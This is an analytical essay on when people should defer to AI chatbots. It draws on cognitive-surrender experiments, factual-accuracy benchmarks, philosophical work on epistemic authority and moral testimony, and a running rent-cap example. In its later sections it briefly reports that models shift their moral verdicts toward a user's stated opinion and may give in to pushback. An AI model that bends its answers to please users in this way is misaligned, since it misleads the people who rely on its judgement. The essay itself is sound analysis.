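People who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave summarise this as a gain of 25 points and a loss of 15, although the loss in this experiment was nearer 14. The 25-point figure includes many trials on which the chatbot was available but participants didn't open it, so the gain from consulting it was probably larger. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) mistakenly describes the 25 points as the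 gain when participants consulted the AI.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. Their confidence averaged 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people working alone, and it wasn't significantly lower among those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot.

The second experiment gave 228 of its 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the one puzzle that each participant attempted without the chatbot. Under the same limit, participants who used the chatbot at least twice still got 71.3% right when it was correct, but 12.1% when it was wrong. In the third experiment, 238 of 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. This combination of rewards and feedback was the only change that clearly helped people tell the chatbot's right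 answers from its wrong ones. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of the right ones.

The last column below applies the general formula to Shaw and Nave's acceptance rates, with a = 0.5.

| Condition | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Chance that an accepted answer is true |
|---|---|---|---|
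| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.54 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.52 |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | 0.48 |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.52 |
| Third, rewards and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 0.62 |

People had money at stake and got immediate feedback, but their filtering only raised the figure from 0.50 to 0.62. We can't tell from the experiment whether the money or the feedback helped more, because the same people got both. The feedback may have been a defeater, since anyone who learned that they had copied a wrong answer had a reason to doubt the next one. People rarely get such feedback outside a laboratory, so the voter may never find out that she has the wrong date.

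Across all of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people followed the chatbot on 73.2% of the trials where they consulted it and it was wrong. This is lower than the 79.8% from the first experiment largely because it includes the group that received rewards and feedback. Shaw and Nave call these cases cognitive surrender. People who trusted AI more were more likely to surrender, and people who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to. In the first experiment, each additional standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by about 3.5.

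The label is stronger than the measure supports. The experiments recorded whether people's final answers matched the chatbot's, but someone who had already settled on 10 cents before the chatbot gave that answer would match it without surrendering anything. More than half of the answers from people working alone were wrong, and many of those were presumably the same tempting answers that the chatbot gave on faulty trials. The drop in accuracy on those trials does show that the chatbot misled many people who would otherwise have got the puzzle right, but the 79.8% overstates how many. The puzzles were also an unusually hard test of filtering, because the errors were the ones people find most plausible and so were harder to catch than, say, an absurd date for a rent cap.

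### Rational on average, blind to errors

Participants did better with this chatbot than without it, even though it was wrong half the time. Their accuracy was 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, which averages to about 51%, or 5 points above what people managed alone. Shaw and Nave do not calculate how reliable the chatbot had to be for access to help, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Access raised accuracy by about 25 points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by about 15 when it was wrong. If the chatbot is right with probability r, the gains and losses balance when 25r = 15(1 − r), so r = 0.375. In this test, access would therefore raise average accuracy if the chatbot were right more than 37.5% of the time, assuming that people would use a better or worse chatbot in the same way.

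This threshold is low because people found the puzzles hard. The average participant working alone was right 45.8% of the time, so if she copied every answer, she would break even with a chatbot that was right equally often. The actual threshold was lower still, probably because participants rejected some wrong answers and because those who opened the chat tended to be the ones who needed it. When people are better at a task, an AI has to be more accurate to help them. In the third experiment, people with rewards and feedback got 64.2% right on the puzzle they did alone. With the chatbot, they got 81.0% right when it was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong, which puts their threshold at about 53%.

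It can be rational to accept nearly everything a chatbot says. Shaw and Nave write that surrender "is not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy when a system is more accurate than the person. Their participants knew ChatGPT as a generally competent system, and nobody had told them that this version would be wrong half the time, so a credence well above 0.5 in each answer was reasonable, at least until feedback showed otherwise.

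If a person accepts everything a chatbot says, the beliefs she gets from it will be exactly as accurate as the chatbot. If it is right 95% of the time, 95 of every 100 beliefs will be true, which may be far more than she could get alone, but she won't know which five are false. Filtering as weak as that in the first experiment would only raise the figure from 95% to about 95.7%. Not knowing which beliefs are false matters little for trivial questions. For a drug dose, high average accuracy doesn't help someone who has accepted one of the false answers.

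She also can't tell when the chatbot gets worse. If its accuracy on some topic fell from 95% to 50%, she would go on accepting its answers, and if the participants in the first experiment are any guide, her confidence would barely change. The defence of her policy depends on the chatbot's track record, so somebody has to keep measuring it. That can be someone else, just as people trust bathroom scales that others have calibrated.

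It is uncertain how far these results extend to ordinary questions. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Shaw calling the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map". The puzzles contain everything needed to solve them, so a participant who doubted the chatbot could work out the answer. The voter can't work out a date by reasoning. She can only judge the reply by what else she knows about the city and any signs of doubt in it, or look at the records if she is willing. How to weigh an AI's answer against one's own reasons is a separate problem, which hardly arises for someone who has none.

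### How reliable current models are

The best models have improved greatly on difficult factual questions within a year. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, covers business, law, health, software, the sciences and the humanities. Its main score runs from −100 to 100. Models gain points for right answers, lose points for wrong ones, and score nothing for declining to answer, so a score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. When the test launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led a ranking from earlier in 2026 with 44. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67, even though the current version of the test has dropped questions that had become too easy.

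Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong, and it declines or only partly answers the remaining 9%. When it gives a full answer, that answer is right about 87% of the time. A user who accepts all of those answers does fairly well on questions that most people couldn't answer.

Claude Fable 5.2 does less well at signalling doubt. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part. For Claude Fable 5.2 the rate is 12 out of 21, or more than half. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. When a model declines instead of giving a wrong answer, its users don't have to catch the error, which matters a great deal if they catch errors as poorly as Shaw and Nave's participants did. A model with the accuracy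 of Claude Fable 5.2 and the hallucination rate of Gemini 4 Carbon would be right in about 99% of its full answers.

A model with a low hallucination rate isn't necessarily useful, though, because it can keep the rate down by declining nearly everything. The third-lowest rate belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. The measure also doesn't distinguish a wrong "1 March 2024" from a wrong "probably March 2024, but check with the city", although the second would put most readers on their guard. In the Wharton article, Shaw describes AI as an expert that "carries few markers of doubt" and rarely says that a subject is outside its area. Gemini 4 Carbon's result suggests that this is no longer true of every model, but Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, still refers to chatbots' "confidence problem" in the subtitle of *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Shaw and Nave suggest showing users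 how certain an answer is, but they didn't test whether this would help. The chatbot in their study gave its wrong answers with full confidence.

Tests closer to everyday use give worse results. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that major models failed to give a correct answer to 57% of financial questions. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports that a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in one test were "highly problematic". Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake images and false claims that were spreading online, and found that they repeated misinformation both before and after it had published articles correcting it.

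These figures aren't directly comparable with the benchmark scores or with each other, because the questions and marking standards differ. The benchmark's top entry is also a leading model at its most thorough setting, which most people don't have on their phones. The spread still shows that there is no single value of a to put into the formula, even for one chatbot. It may be high for the date of a famous treaty and low for a rumour that began this morning. For the date of a city's rent cap, it could be anywhere in between, because the date is on record but local, and the council may have amended the rules since the model's training ended. If the reply links to the city's own page, the voter can quickly check the date there.

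## Letting an AI's judgement replace one's own

The voter concludes that the rent-cap measure doesn't cover her, because it exempts leases signed before this year and she signed hers four years ago. She tells the chatbot when she signed and that she renewed in March, then asks whether she is covered. It says she is, because a renewal counts as a new lease. If she accepts this, she gives up a conclusion she had reasons for. A doctor does the same when she drops her own diagnosis because an AI system has proposed another. In both cases somebody can eventually find out who was right, since the city's housing office can rule on the lease and a biopsy may settle the diagnosis. Checks like these make it possible to measure how reliable the person and the AI each are, and the main argument for deferring starts from such measurements.

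### Whether an AI can be an epistemic authority

An epistemic authority for a person is a source that is much better placed than she is to find the truth on some subject. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022) gives several versions of this definition. In the fullest one, the person must correctly believe that the source is much better placed, and the source must be able and willing to help her with her question. Authority is relative to a person, a subject and a time, so a grandmother can be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe without being an expert on fish. Because the gap must be substantial, someone who is right 80% of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time.

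The philosopher Rico Hauswald argues that AI systems can be authorities. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) describes the problem he was trying to solve. On the standard view, an authority knows or understands more than the novice, which requires beliefs, and language models have none. Yet people deal with these models much as a novice deals with an expert. One could deny that the models are authorities, credit them with beliefs, or change the definition of authority. Hauswald chooses the last option. On his account, deferring to a model means treating its output as a sign that something is true. The sign has to be reliable, and strong enough for the user to adopt the belief it suggests.

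Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, also accepts that AI systems can be authorities. He finds it very plausible that some already are, and counts this as a reason to reject definitions of authority that require beliefs. But he says few current systems easily meet the standard, which requires sustained accuracy in a subject, continuing checks on that accuracy, and some way for users to notice when something has gone wrong. Medical imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical validation come close.

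Mizrahi would withhold the status because language models may be "bullshit machines", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of bullshit as speech produced without concern for whether it is true, and because they cannot take responsibility for their output. Hauswald replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective with *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* A barometer has no concern for the truth and still helps to predict rain. Indifference to truth is a bad sign in a person because people who don't care about the truth tend to get things wrong. But if researchers can test an AI on thousands of cases, the results are better evidence of its accuracy than its lack of concern is.

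*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and colleagues, 2025) argues that if nobody can hold a machine responsible for its output, this limits when the output can serve as a reason for belief. A solicitor who misreads a lease may have to pay for the mistake, which gives her a motive to be careful and her client some protection if she is wrong. That is a sensible reason to hire a solicitor when the stakes are high, but her liability doesn't make her more likely to be right than an AI system with a better record.

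Other philosophers separate authority from expertise. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that an AI can have genuine expertise, however accurate its predictions are. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply to a similar critic that comparing AI with experts was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. Jäger's example of the grandmother shows that someone can have one without the other. For the voter, the important questions are whether the chatbot is much more reliable than she is about leases and whether she has good grounds to think so.

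### The track-record argument

Linda Zagzebski is the best-known defender of preemption, the view that an authority's belief is a reason that, in her words, "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". According to Jäger, this view requires a person both to adopt the authority's belief, with the authority's degree of confidence, and to stop basing it on any of their own reasons.

Zagzebski's main argument goes back to Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law and politics. Applied to the voter and an AI, it runs as follows:

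1. On questions of this kind, the AI is right more often than she is.
2. If she adopts its answer every time, she will be right as often as it is.
3. If she sometimes follows her own reasons against it, she will be right less often.
4. She wants to be right as often as possible.
5. So she should adopt its answer every time and let that answer replace her own reasons.

Suppose the AI is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions about leases and the voter on 70%. Suppose also that "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be true and that the two make their errors independently. Over 100 questions, the results would on average be:

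| | She is right | She is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | 66.5 | 28.5 |
| The AI is wrong | 3.5 | 1.5 |

She and the AI disagree on 32 questions, and the AI is right on 28.5 of those, so the probability that it is right when they disagree is 28.5/32, or about 0.89. She gets 95 questions right if she always follows the AI, 82.5 if she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, and 70 if she always trusts herself.

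The third premise has an exception, because she could do better than the AI if she could recognise some of the 3.5 questions on which she is right and it is wrong. Overruling the AI helps only if she is right more than half the times she does it. When they disagree, the AI is right about eight times as often as she is, so she needs a signal that is more than eight times as likely to appear in a disagreement where the AI is wrong as in one where it is right. Her feeling of confidence is unlikely to be that good a signal.

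The conclusion also goes further than the premises justify. They support adopting the AI's answer that the measure covers her, but they don't show that her own reading should count for nothing. She could give her reading some weight, judge that the AI's answer outweighs it, and still believe that the measure covers her.

Constantin and Grundmann, in a text also titled *Epistemic Authority*, offer an argument that would close this gap. Learning what an authority believes usually gives a layperson reason to think that the belief comes from a better evaluation of her own evidence. This is an undercutting defeater: it takes away a reason for a conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false, as does the news that a chatbot used an old timetable. The voter can no longer rely on her own impression of the clauses in her lease if a better reader of leases has gone through them too. But the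 argument works only if the authority has seen her evidence. Grundmann holds in *Preemptive Authority* that experts typically have. This chatbot has only the dates when she signed and renewed.

Arnon Keren bases his argument for preemption on the nature of trust. A speaker who tells someone something invites the hearer to trust her, and trusting means lowering one's guard. A hearer who still weighs her own reasons is guarding against error, so she hasn't fully accepted the invitation. Jäger replies that this doesn't settle whether accepting is rational, and that trust comes in degrees, so a hearer can lower her guard only partly. The argument is weaker still for AI, since a chatbot probably doesn't intend to invite anyone's trust.

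### Three objections, and whether AI makes them worse

Authorities can miss things that a layperson knows. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet via points A and B. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet via C and D, gave no reason and took off. Bocheński followed. Nothing in the story suggests that the instructor had considered Bocheński's reasons, which may have been good.

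Lange believes that AI makes such uncritical deference more likely. Because a system's reasoning is hidden and its record is impressive, users may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account, and may come to regard it as infallible. Lange offers no experiments to support this psychological prediction. A chatbot could also make such deference less likely, because the voter typed in the details herself and can see what she left out, whereas Bocheński couldn't tell what his instructor had considered.

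Constantin and Grundmann answer the original objection by arguing that when a layperson has a method at least as good as the authority's, the question falls outside the authority's domain, and she may use her own reasons. For example, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye tonight, but a layperson looks up at a clear sky and sees no comet. Jäger finds this reply odd because it implies that the astronomer also loses her authority when the layperson does see the comet. That consequence seems tolerable. The astronomer was better at predicting the comet's return but not at seeing whether it had appeared, so losing authority over what is visible tonight doesn't discredit her. Similarly, the voter can defer to an AI about housing law and still trust her own reading of the date printed on her lease.

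The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that preemption can keep people attached to bad authorities. Someone raised among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that their leaders are the best guides to the truth, and preemption would require him to set aside the reasons that could change his mind. Jäger notes that this objection works only if anyone a person believes to be an authority counts as one. If an authority must really be better placed to know the truth, a racist leader doesn't qualify. This reply defends the theory but doesn't help the follower, who can't tell that his leader isn't an authority.

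Grundmann helps the layperson somewhat by restricting preemption to reasons within the authority's own subject. The layperson may still reject a claim because other authorities disagree, because it contradicts itself, or because it conflicts with what another discipline has established. Jäger replies that a layperson in a thoroughly corrupt community may have none of these grounds available.

Lange thinks that entrenchment is also worse with AI, which can influence what else people see and lacks the hesitation and self-doubt that sometimes show that a person shouldn't be trusted. He is right that a slanted system would be hard to detect if it shaped much of what someone read. But putting the same question to a rival company's chatbot takes a minute, far less time than leaving a sect. Some current models also show a kind of hesitation, declining most of the questions they would otherwise get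 wrong.

The remaining objection is that a person who had good reasons for a belief is worse off if she stops relying on them. Jäger points out that good teachers want pupils to see which of their reasons were sound and where they went wrong, and don't usually want them to swap those reasons for the teacher's verdict. Lange argues that the loss is greater with AI because current systems "do not provide reasons in the same way that humans do". In his example, a doctor defers to a diagnostic system without knowing which features it weighed most heavily, and is left with no grounds for the diagnosis.

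Even this doctor has some grounds for her belief if the system has a well-tested record, though she has lost her understanding of why the belief is true. Lange's description fits a system that takes a scan and returns a probability of cancer, but it fits current chatbots badly because they can point to the relevant clause, explain how it applies and respond to objections.

A chatbot's explanation may still not describe how it arrived at the answer, but that matters less when the explanation is easy to check. If the chatbot cites the section that treats renewals as new leases, the voter can read that section and then rely on the text more than on the chatbot. An explanation of a scan is harder to check. It might describe a shadow on the lung when the system had responded to the type of scanner, and a doctor who found the explanation plausible wouldn't notice.

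### Weighing the AI's answer

On the total evidence view, an authority's word is a weighty reason to combine with one's own. If the sources are independent, they are easiest to combine using odds. The voter starts at even odds on whether the measure covers her. The AI's "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and her own "no" multiplies them by 0.30/0.70, giving about 8.1 to 1, the probability of 0.89 found above. If she had also thought she was covered, the odds would have been 19 × 0.70/0.30, or about 44 to 1, a probability of 0.98.

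Preemption and the total evidence view therefore lead to the same belief in both cases, but the two views differ in how confident she should be. The difference matters in practice when more evidence comes in. Suppose she asks a friend who works in lettings and is right about such questions 80% of the time, and the friend agrees with her. Then a neighbour who is right 75% of the time also agrees with her. The table gives the probability that the AI's answer is right, first without counting her own reading and then counting it.

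| What she has learned | Own reading set aside | Own reading counted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI disagrees with her | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| The AI agrees with her | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| The AI disagrees, and the friend sides with her | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| The AI disagrees, and the friend and neighbour side with her | 0.61 | 0.40 |

In the last row, she should think the AI is probably wrong if she counts her own reading, but should still believe the AI if she sets that reading aside. A stricter preemptionist would also set aside the friend and the neighbour, since both are less reliable than the AI, and would stay at 0.95 throughout. If the friend and the neighbour both got their view from the same leaflet, they aren't independent and count as little more than one adviser.

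The second row shows why agreement is a problem for preemption. Under preemption, a person who finds that an authority shares her belief has to drop her own reasons for it, even though keeping them would justify more confidence. Jäger also raised this problem in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016). Some critics of preemption accept it when a person has no idea of the answer and the authority is highly reliable. She then has almost no reasons of her own to set aside, so the two columns would be nearly the same.

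### When the AI already has her reasons

These figures are based on the assumption that the voter's reading adds information to the AI's answer. Suppose she now gives the AI the whole lease and explains why she thinks she is exempt, and it still answers that she is covered. Preemptionists would say that weighing her reasons again would count them twice, because the AI's answer already reflects them.

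Whether they are right depends on how her disagreement relates to the AI's mistakes. If she would be just as likely to disagree when the AI is right as when it is wrong, her disagreement carries no information about who is right, and the total evidence view gives 0.95, the same as preemption. But her disagreement can still be informative when she and the AI share the same evidence. Two proofreaders working on the same page miss different errors, so the second is useful even though both have the same text. If the voter's mistakes are still independent of the AI's after she has pasted in the lease, 0.89 remains the right figure.

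Giving the AI her argument may also change how reliable it is. It may do better with the full text, or worse if it tends to give in to users who push back.

### Lange's four triggers

Lange proposes a rule for applying the total evidence view. A user should defer to an artificial authority unless one of four conditions leads her to withhold or reconsider:

- Domain mismatch: the question lies outside the subject on which tests have shown the AI to be reliable.
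- Signs of unreliability: there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- Conflicting authority: a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- Novel evidence: she has reasons of her own that the AI plausibly did not consider.

This is closer to preemption than the name suggests, since Lange's user simply adopts the AI's answer when none of the conditions holds. Grundmann could accept most of the exceptions too. On his account, experts have authority only within a domain, and they have it because they are reliable there. He also lets laypeople take other authorities' disagreement into account. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a form of preemption on which people may disagree with authorities only in a limited range of cases. The clearest remaining difference between Lange and Grundmann is over novel evidence, which Grundmann thinks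 a layperson seldom has.

The rule also fails to account for accumulated evidence. Neither the friend nor the neighbour is comparable in reliability to an AI that is right 95% of the time, so neither triggers the condition about conflicting authorities. But their views, combined with the voter's own reading, lower the probability that the AI is right to 0.40. A user who followed the rule would keep deferring even when her total evidence suggested that the AI was probably wrong.

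Laypeople will find some of these conditions much easier to apply than others. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* distinguishes recognising an expert from recognising when one of the expert's judgements is authoritative, which is a useful distinction for chatbots. The voter may know from published tests that her chatbot is good at law in general without knowing whether anyone has tested it on her city's rent rules. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, reviews the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge.

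One person will find it hard to gather evidence that a chatbot is unreliable. Suppose she checks 20 answers and finds them all correct. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time has about a 12% chance of producing that result, and one that is right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance. The result is therefore only about three times as likely with the better chatbot.

A conflicting authority is easier to find, because she can ask a second chatbot or a tenants' advice service. Watson (2025) argues in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts. But Lange's rule requires her only to stop deferring until she knows more, not to settle the disagreement. Agreement between two chatbots is less reassuring than it looks, because both may have learned the same mistake from the same text.

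Users are best placed to apply the condition about novel evidence. Suppose a clause in the voter's lease provides that any renewal merely extends the original agreement. The clause bears directly on the reason the chatbot gave, but the chatbot didn't have it. She can paste it in and ask again, which is one of the responses Lange recommends and would have been harder for Bocheński.

Lange's list does not include a strong feeling that the AI must be wrong, and Grundmann gives a good reason to leave it off. Suppose someone adds 12 metres to a rope tied tightly around the equator and lifts it evenly. Whatever the size of the planet, the rope will be 12/(2π), or about 1.9 metres, above the ground, but most people guess close to zero. A person who rejected the 1.9-metre answer from a chatbot because it sounded absurd would miss a correction she needed.

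### Whether people improve on a stronger AI

AI now does much better than people on some expert tasks. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports on a study published in *Science* in October 2026. The company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

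These scores compare the system with physicians, so they don't show what a physician would do with its verdict. They do give a rough idea of how overruling it would affect accuracy. If errors were independent, the system would be right and the physician wrong in 53% of the very hard cases (0.83 × 0.64), and the reverse would be true in 6% (0.17 × 0.36), a ratio of nearly nine to one. For the emergency cases, the ratio is about four and a half to one. Errors are probably not independent, because the same cases are often obscure to both.

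Experiments suggest that people often fail to get the full benefit of an AI that outperforms them. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve on the people's results when the people were better than the AI, but it tended to worsen the AI's results when the AI was better.

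*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) found something similar in a trial with 50 physicians. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on diagnostic cases, and those with only conventional resources had 74%. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Access to GPT-4 hardly helped the physicians, perhaps because some kept to their first opinion or didn't know how to use the chatbot well. These experiments used much older systems, and today's doctors have had more practice with AI.

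Shaw and Nave's participants made the opposite mistake and followed most of a chatbot's wrong answers. Both results could occur because people are poor at telling an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. If so, urging doctors to trust AI more or less would only replace one kind of error with the other. A physician is most likely to improve on a stronger system when she has information it wasn't given, such as a rash she noticed during the examination. If she adds the rash to the case and asks again, she doesn't have to decide alone how much it should count against the system's diagnosis.

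## Adopting an AI's verdict on a contested question

The voter's chatbot tells her that rent caps reduce home building and are unfair to people still looking for a home. Economists disagree about the effect on building, but they share data and methods that may one day settle it. People disagree about fairness even when they accept all the same figures, because they give different weight to a current tenant's security, a newcomer's chances and a landlord's property rights. When she asked about her lease, the housing office could rule on who was right, but nobody can currently do that for either of these questions.

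### Judging a source without an agreed check

The track-record argument for deferring requires counting the AI's right answers, which people can't do on contested questions. The voter might instead extrapolate from questions whose answers people can check. An AI that does well on economics exams and housing law probably has some of the skills the building question requires, such as finding the relevant studies and noticing a bad comparison. The extrapolation is much weaker for fairness, because someone can know every study of rent caps and still give too little weight to the tenants' interests.

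Suppose someone thinks there is an equal chance that the AI is right on 90% of contested questions and that it is right on only 50%, no better than a coin flip. If she starts out 50% confident in a claim and the AI says it is true, her confidence should rise to 70%, the average of the two rates. It will stay there however many questions she asks, unless there is an agreed way to check the AI's answers. If there is, she could score fifty of them and learn which kind of AI she has, and her confidence would end up near 90% or back at 50%.

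The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree when she can't judge their evidence. He listed five things she could consider: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with each, how people who assess experts judge them, the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

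The evidence Goldman says a novice can use to judge experts helps less with a chatbot. He didn't expect a novice to follow technical arguments, but he thought she could notice that one expert always had an answer to the other's objections. A chatbot can produce rebuttals for whichever side she asks it to take. Goldman also warned that extra experts add little if they only repeat what a leader thinks, and the same problem arises when counting chatbots that learned from the same text. Bias is easier to assess, since no AI company has an obvious stake in one city's rent cap.

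Goldman pointed out that non-experts can check some track records, since anyone can see whether an eclipse happens, even if only an astronomer could have predicted it. A forecast that a cap will cut building by a fifth can be partly checked this way. Anyone can count the new flats, but economists would still argue about how many the city would have built without the cap. A judgment that the cap is fair can't be checked this way, because no later event will show whether it was.

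In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga argued that when you disagree with someone, the weight you give their opinion should depend on how likely you would have thought them to be right before you worked through the dispute yourself. This likelihood is easy to estimate when two friends disagree about which horse won a race, because each knows how good the other's eyesight is. It is much harder to estimate when they disagree about abortion, because they probably also disagree about related questions, such as what makes someone a person and what the state may forbid. If one of them sets aside her views on all these questions, she has too little left to judge her friend's reliability, but if she keeps them, she already thinks her friend is wrong about most of the subject.

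The voter would run into the same problem if she tested her chatbot by asking about evictions, inheritance tax and squatters. She would have to judge its answers by her own views, so it would score well if it shared her politics. If she then deferred to it on rent caps, she would be doing little more than relying on her own views.

Elga's argument can make it too easy to dismiss opponents. People who disagree about fairness can still agree that a good judge knows the facts, listens to both sides and doesn't change her verdict for no reason. Researchers can test an AI for this kind of consistency far more thoroughly than they could test a person.

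### Tests of consistency

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, reviewed 69 evaluations of models' moral competence from 2020 to 2025. In 52 of them, researchers scored the models' moral verdicts against a reference, such as the judgements of experts or of people recruited online. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people may disagree on many of these questions, and recommend testing whether verdicts are reasonable and consistent.

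Tennant, Henke and colleagues ran a large test of this kind in June 2026 (*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*). They took 200 dilemmas without an obvious right answer, each with one consideration for an action and one against, and simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user asked what to do. They varied details that shouldn't affect the advice. None of the four models tested (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro) passed on every criterion.

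Irrelevant remarks about the weather didn't change the four models' judgements. But swapping the order of the two considerations changed them in 13% to 22% of cases, and splitting the considerations across two messages instead of one changed them in 10% to 24%. When the considerations came in separate messages, the models tended to favour whichever came last. The GPT and Gemini models' judgements also shifted towards the user's stated opinion, by an average of 2% to 6.5% of the scale. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift. But in dilemmas about what an AI agent should do, its judgements also barely changed when the user gave it a relevant new reason in favour of acting, so it may to some extent resist relevant reasons as well as pressure.

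Newer models have since replaced these four. Tennant and colleagues also used close cases, where a small change can alter the verdict, and didn't repeat each conversation to measure random variation. But chance can't explain why the models favoured the later consideration.

Results like these can set an upper limit on a model's reliability even if nobody knows the right verdicts. Suppose each dilemma has a right answer, and a model switches between "do it" and "don't" in 20% of dilemmas when the order changes. One of its two verdicts on each of those dilemmas is wrong, so at least 10% of all its verdicts are wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because the model may also be wrong when it gives the same verdict twice.

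The voter can run a small version of this test by describing the rent cap in two new conversations, once with the tenants' case last and once with the landlords'. If the verdict changes, she has a reason not to rely on either answer. If it stays the same, she has learned fairly little, because an AI that favored one side regardless of the arguments would also give the same verdict twice.

### Taking someone's word on a moral question

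Some philosophers think that a person shouldn't simply take even a reliable AI's word on what is fair. Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), describes Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has begun to see that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, Eleanor asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but thinks she doesn't understand why. For Hills, understanding includes being able to explain the reasons and apply them to new cases. Eleanor also can't refuse a steak for the reasons that make eating it wrong, and Hills thinks her refusal has less moral worth as a result.

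Sarah McGrath asks why deferring on a purely moral question seems odd when deferring about directions or medicine doesn't. Part of her answer is that we want people to do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. She also points out that we can't independently check who the moral experts are, whereas anyone can compare a weather forecast with the weather. A better way of identifying experts would provide that check, but Eleanor would still not understand why eating meat is wrong.

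*Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) reviews further arguments against moral deference. The philosopher Robert Howell argues that people develop virtues through practice, so someone who always defers does not develop them. Iskra Fileva argues that members of a community owe it to each other to use their own moral judgement, because otherwise nobody catches the mistakes of priests, parents and philosophers.

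Paulina Sliwa's *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) supports moral deference. People often ask friends for moral advice, she argues, and they often should. Someone in a bitter dispute with her sister may know that anger is distorting her judgement. Asking a calmer friend whether she owes an apology shows that she cares about doing right, and if she apologises because the friend told her to, her action can still have moral worth. Sliwa thinks Eleanor's case seems odd mainly because eating meat is controversial, which makes it hard to know whom to trust. By that standard, deferring about whether to apologise is easier to justify than deferring about whether rent caps are fair.

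Sliwa is right about ordinary advice, and the pessimists sometimes give too much weight to the believer's own moral development. A vote on a rent cap affects thousands of tenants and landlords. If the voter really had a more reliable guide, voting worse for the sake of practice would be rather self-indulgent.

Hills's argument applies to AI with little change, because it concerns what the hearer understands, not who the speaker is. A chatbot does have an advantage over Eleanor's friend, since it will explain its reasons for as long as she likes and the friend may not. Fileva's argument becomes more serious with AI. If one town defers to its priest, people in the next town may notice his mistakes, but a popular chatbot could give millions of people in many towns the same mistaken verdict.

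Sliwa's defence is somewhat weaker when the adviser is a chatbot. The friend probably knows the sister too and has seen how earlier quarrels ended, while the chatbot has heard only one side. The chatbot has the advantage of not being angry with anyone, but Tennant and colleagues' results suggest that its advice may depend on which side's argument the user mentions last. A separate question is whether values that someone takes from an AI can be authentically her own.

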